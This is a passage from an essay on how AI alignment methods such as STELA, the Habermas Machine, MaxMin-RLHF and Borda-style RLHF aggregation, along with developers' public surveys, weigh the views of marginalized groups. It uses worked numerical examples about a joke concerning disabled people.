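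In their other proposals, Kay and colleagues give marginalized people a larger role. They want developers to trust communities' expertise more, and suggest paying differently for different kinds of data. They also outline a way to test whether a model repeats stories that discredit a group. Researchers would ask members of the group which stories do this, write prompts based on those stories, and then ask the group to judge the model's answers. Letting the group help define the problem and decide whether the model has it comes close to deference, but only on a question about which the group has relevant experience.

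The STELA project, which Stevie Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, also went directly to the people affected. It held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave, using examples of models' answers to draw out views that a general survey might have missed. Because these groups had their own discussions, their members did not first have to persuade a majority that a problem existed. The project did not count their votes more heavily than other people's, and a developer would still have to decide what to do if a group's norms conflicted with everyone else's.

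Several more recent proposals also recommend listening to small groups without saying how much their views should count. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, argue that authority over AI should depend more on exposure to its harms than on cultural identity. They want content moderators and speakers of marginalized languages, for example, to have a say in what AI systems do and be able to contest it. Their argument rests partly on how much these people have at stake. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, wants developers to include several systems of knowledge and keep the result open to challenge.

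Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, consider people affected by a system they don't use, such as patients whose doctors use AI to take notes. They say there is no formula for deciding which of these people to prioritize. They suggest asking who is poorly represented in design decisions and who is most likely to be harmed, and then involving those people from the start.

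The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, gives people on the losing side a second chance to be heard. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements they might all accept. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and combines the rankings to choose one. The members then criticize the chosen draft, and the system revises it. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

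In the joke example, the first draft might say the joke is harmless. After hearing from the disabled judges, the system might add that people shouldn't tell it at work, where a disabled colleague can't easily walk away. This revision uses the dissenters' reasons as well as their verdict. But a revision can also mention an objection politely without changing anything that matters. The dissenters are whoever disagrees with the majority on that question, so the method works the same way for a marginalized person and a powerful one.

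### Serving the least satisfied group

Some researchers would change the training method instead of the rules. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. It then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied. They justify this on egalitarian grounds, rather than by claiming that the group knows more.

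Suppose a user asks for the joke about disabled people, and two groups rate three possible answers out of ten:

| Answer | 90 non-disabled people | Ten disabled people | Average | Least satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the joke | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Decline | 4 | 7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Tell a different joke | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 6 |

A model trained to maximize average satisfaction would tell the joke, while a model that served the least satisfied group would tell a different joke. Switching jokes lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the 90 people and raises it by seven points for each of the ten.

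But the least satisfied group may not be marginalized. Suppose five of the 90 enjoy only cruel jokes and form a group of their own. They rate the original joke 7 and both alternatives 0. The lowest rating is now 1 if the model tells the joke and 0 if it does anything else, so under the rule the model should tell it. The rule protects these five people as much as it protected the ten disabled people, and it would do so even if their group had only one member.

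There is also a technical problem, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers' scores. Adding six points to every score in the disabled group's column would not change any choice that the model predicts, but it would make the group appear more satisfied with everything. The lowest scores would then be 7 for telling the joke and 6 for telling a different one, so the original joke would win. Before asking which group is worst off, a developer has to decide how to put the groups' scores on the same scale, and people's choices between answers can't determine that.

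Equal votes sometimes lead to a compromise too. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealized case, standard RLHF ranks answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. An answer's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 62 of 100 people prefer the original joke, then a different joke, then a refusal, while the other 38 prefer the different joke, then a refusal, then the original. The original scores 62%, but the different joke scores 69%, the average of the 38% who prefer it to the original and the 100% who prefer it to a refusal.

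The different joke wins without extra weight for anyone. But if the developer keeps only the majority's choice in each comparison, the original joke beats both alternatives. Keeping the full split of votes can therefore help an outvoted group, if the model can offer an acceptable compromise.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's staff, advised by outside experts, wrote the constitution that the company published for its model Claude in January 2026. It lists the protection of vulnerable groups among the many values Claude should weigh. This gives weight to those groups' interests, but it doesn't give their members' moral judgments extra weight in deciding what the document says. The difference matters because a developer who wants to protect disabled people can still be wrong about what harms them.

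OpenAI calls its public-input work "collective alignment". In August 2025, it reported on a survey that asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, and changed some of the rules where people disagreed with them. The survey sought the views of the public at large, and OpenAI kept the final decision.

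Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a much larger survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, carried out in November and December 2025 to learn how the public "thinks and feels about AI". When people chose their top three hopes for AI, 36% included helping people with disabilities, second only to curing diseases, at 48%. That is encouraging, but a developer can't learn from it what disabled people would regard as help. Respondents could share their views on AI, but they didn't vote on Claude's rules.

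Results for the whole public can also hide serious mistakes about small groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an answer. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group but still gets the overall figure of 50% right. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a model that is wrong by 50 points about that group and right about everyone else misses the overall figure by only five points.

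The developer could check for this with a large survey. A representative sample of 52,000 would include about 520 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, enough to estimate the group's opinion to within about four or five percentage points. A sample of 1,002 would include about ten. With the larger sample, the developer could see where the group disagrees with everyone else and ask its members why, without first deciding how many votes each of them should have.
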